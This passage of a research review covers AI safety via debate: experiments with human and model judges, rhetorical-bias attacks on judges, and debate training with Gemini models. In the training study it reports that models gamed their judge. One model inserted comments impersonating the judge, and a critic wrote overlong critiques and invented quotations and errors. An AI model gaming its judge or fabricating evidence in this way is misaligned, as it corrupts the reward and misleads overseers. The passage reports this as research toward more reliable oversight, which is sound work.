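The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to confirm it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single independent critique. A full debate may be unnecessary for problems like these, where the judge can test an objection directly.

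Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person chose between a true and a false statement on a specialised topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant who argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

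The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds, because people who started at 41.3% would have gained almost nine points just by guessing between the two options. After the debate, more than four in ten still chose the false statement. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that change, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

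Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. These models usually knew the answer beforehand, so they had less room to improve than the human judges and more correct answers that a persuasive false argument could overturn.

Debaters may also win through rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a test of whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges. The test uses only debates in which the trick had already swayed a model judge, so it can show that people are vulnerable to selected tricks, but not how often ordinary debates mislead them.

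### Training with debate

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Models trained to win learn whatever convinces the judge, and this is the pressure that makes proxy rewards fail. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge saw only a solution, written by the model in the role of Alice. In debate training, the same model, in the role of Bob, also wrote a critique before the judge voted. If a fraction r of the judge's eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was r and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

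Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. For example, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Bob's effect on peak accuracy is small. Avoiding the later decline is probably more valuable, because developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

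Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, he wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Bob's instructions also told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward favoured criticism, and he rarely confirmed them late in training.

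When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, Bob invented quotations and errors. Letting Alice reply then helped the judge and improved her own accuracy, although she responded partly with capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He improved only slowly, even though he could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones when he acted as the judge.

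Kenton and colleagues could observe these results because every problem had a known answer. They expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective tasks, where there is no known answer that researchers could use to detect that training has gone wrong.
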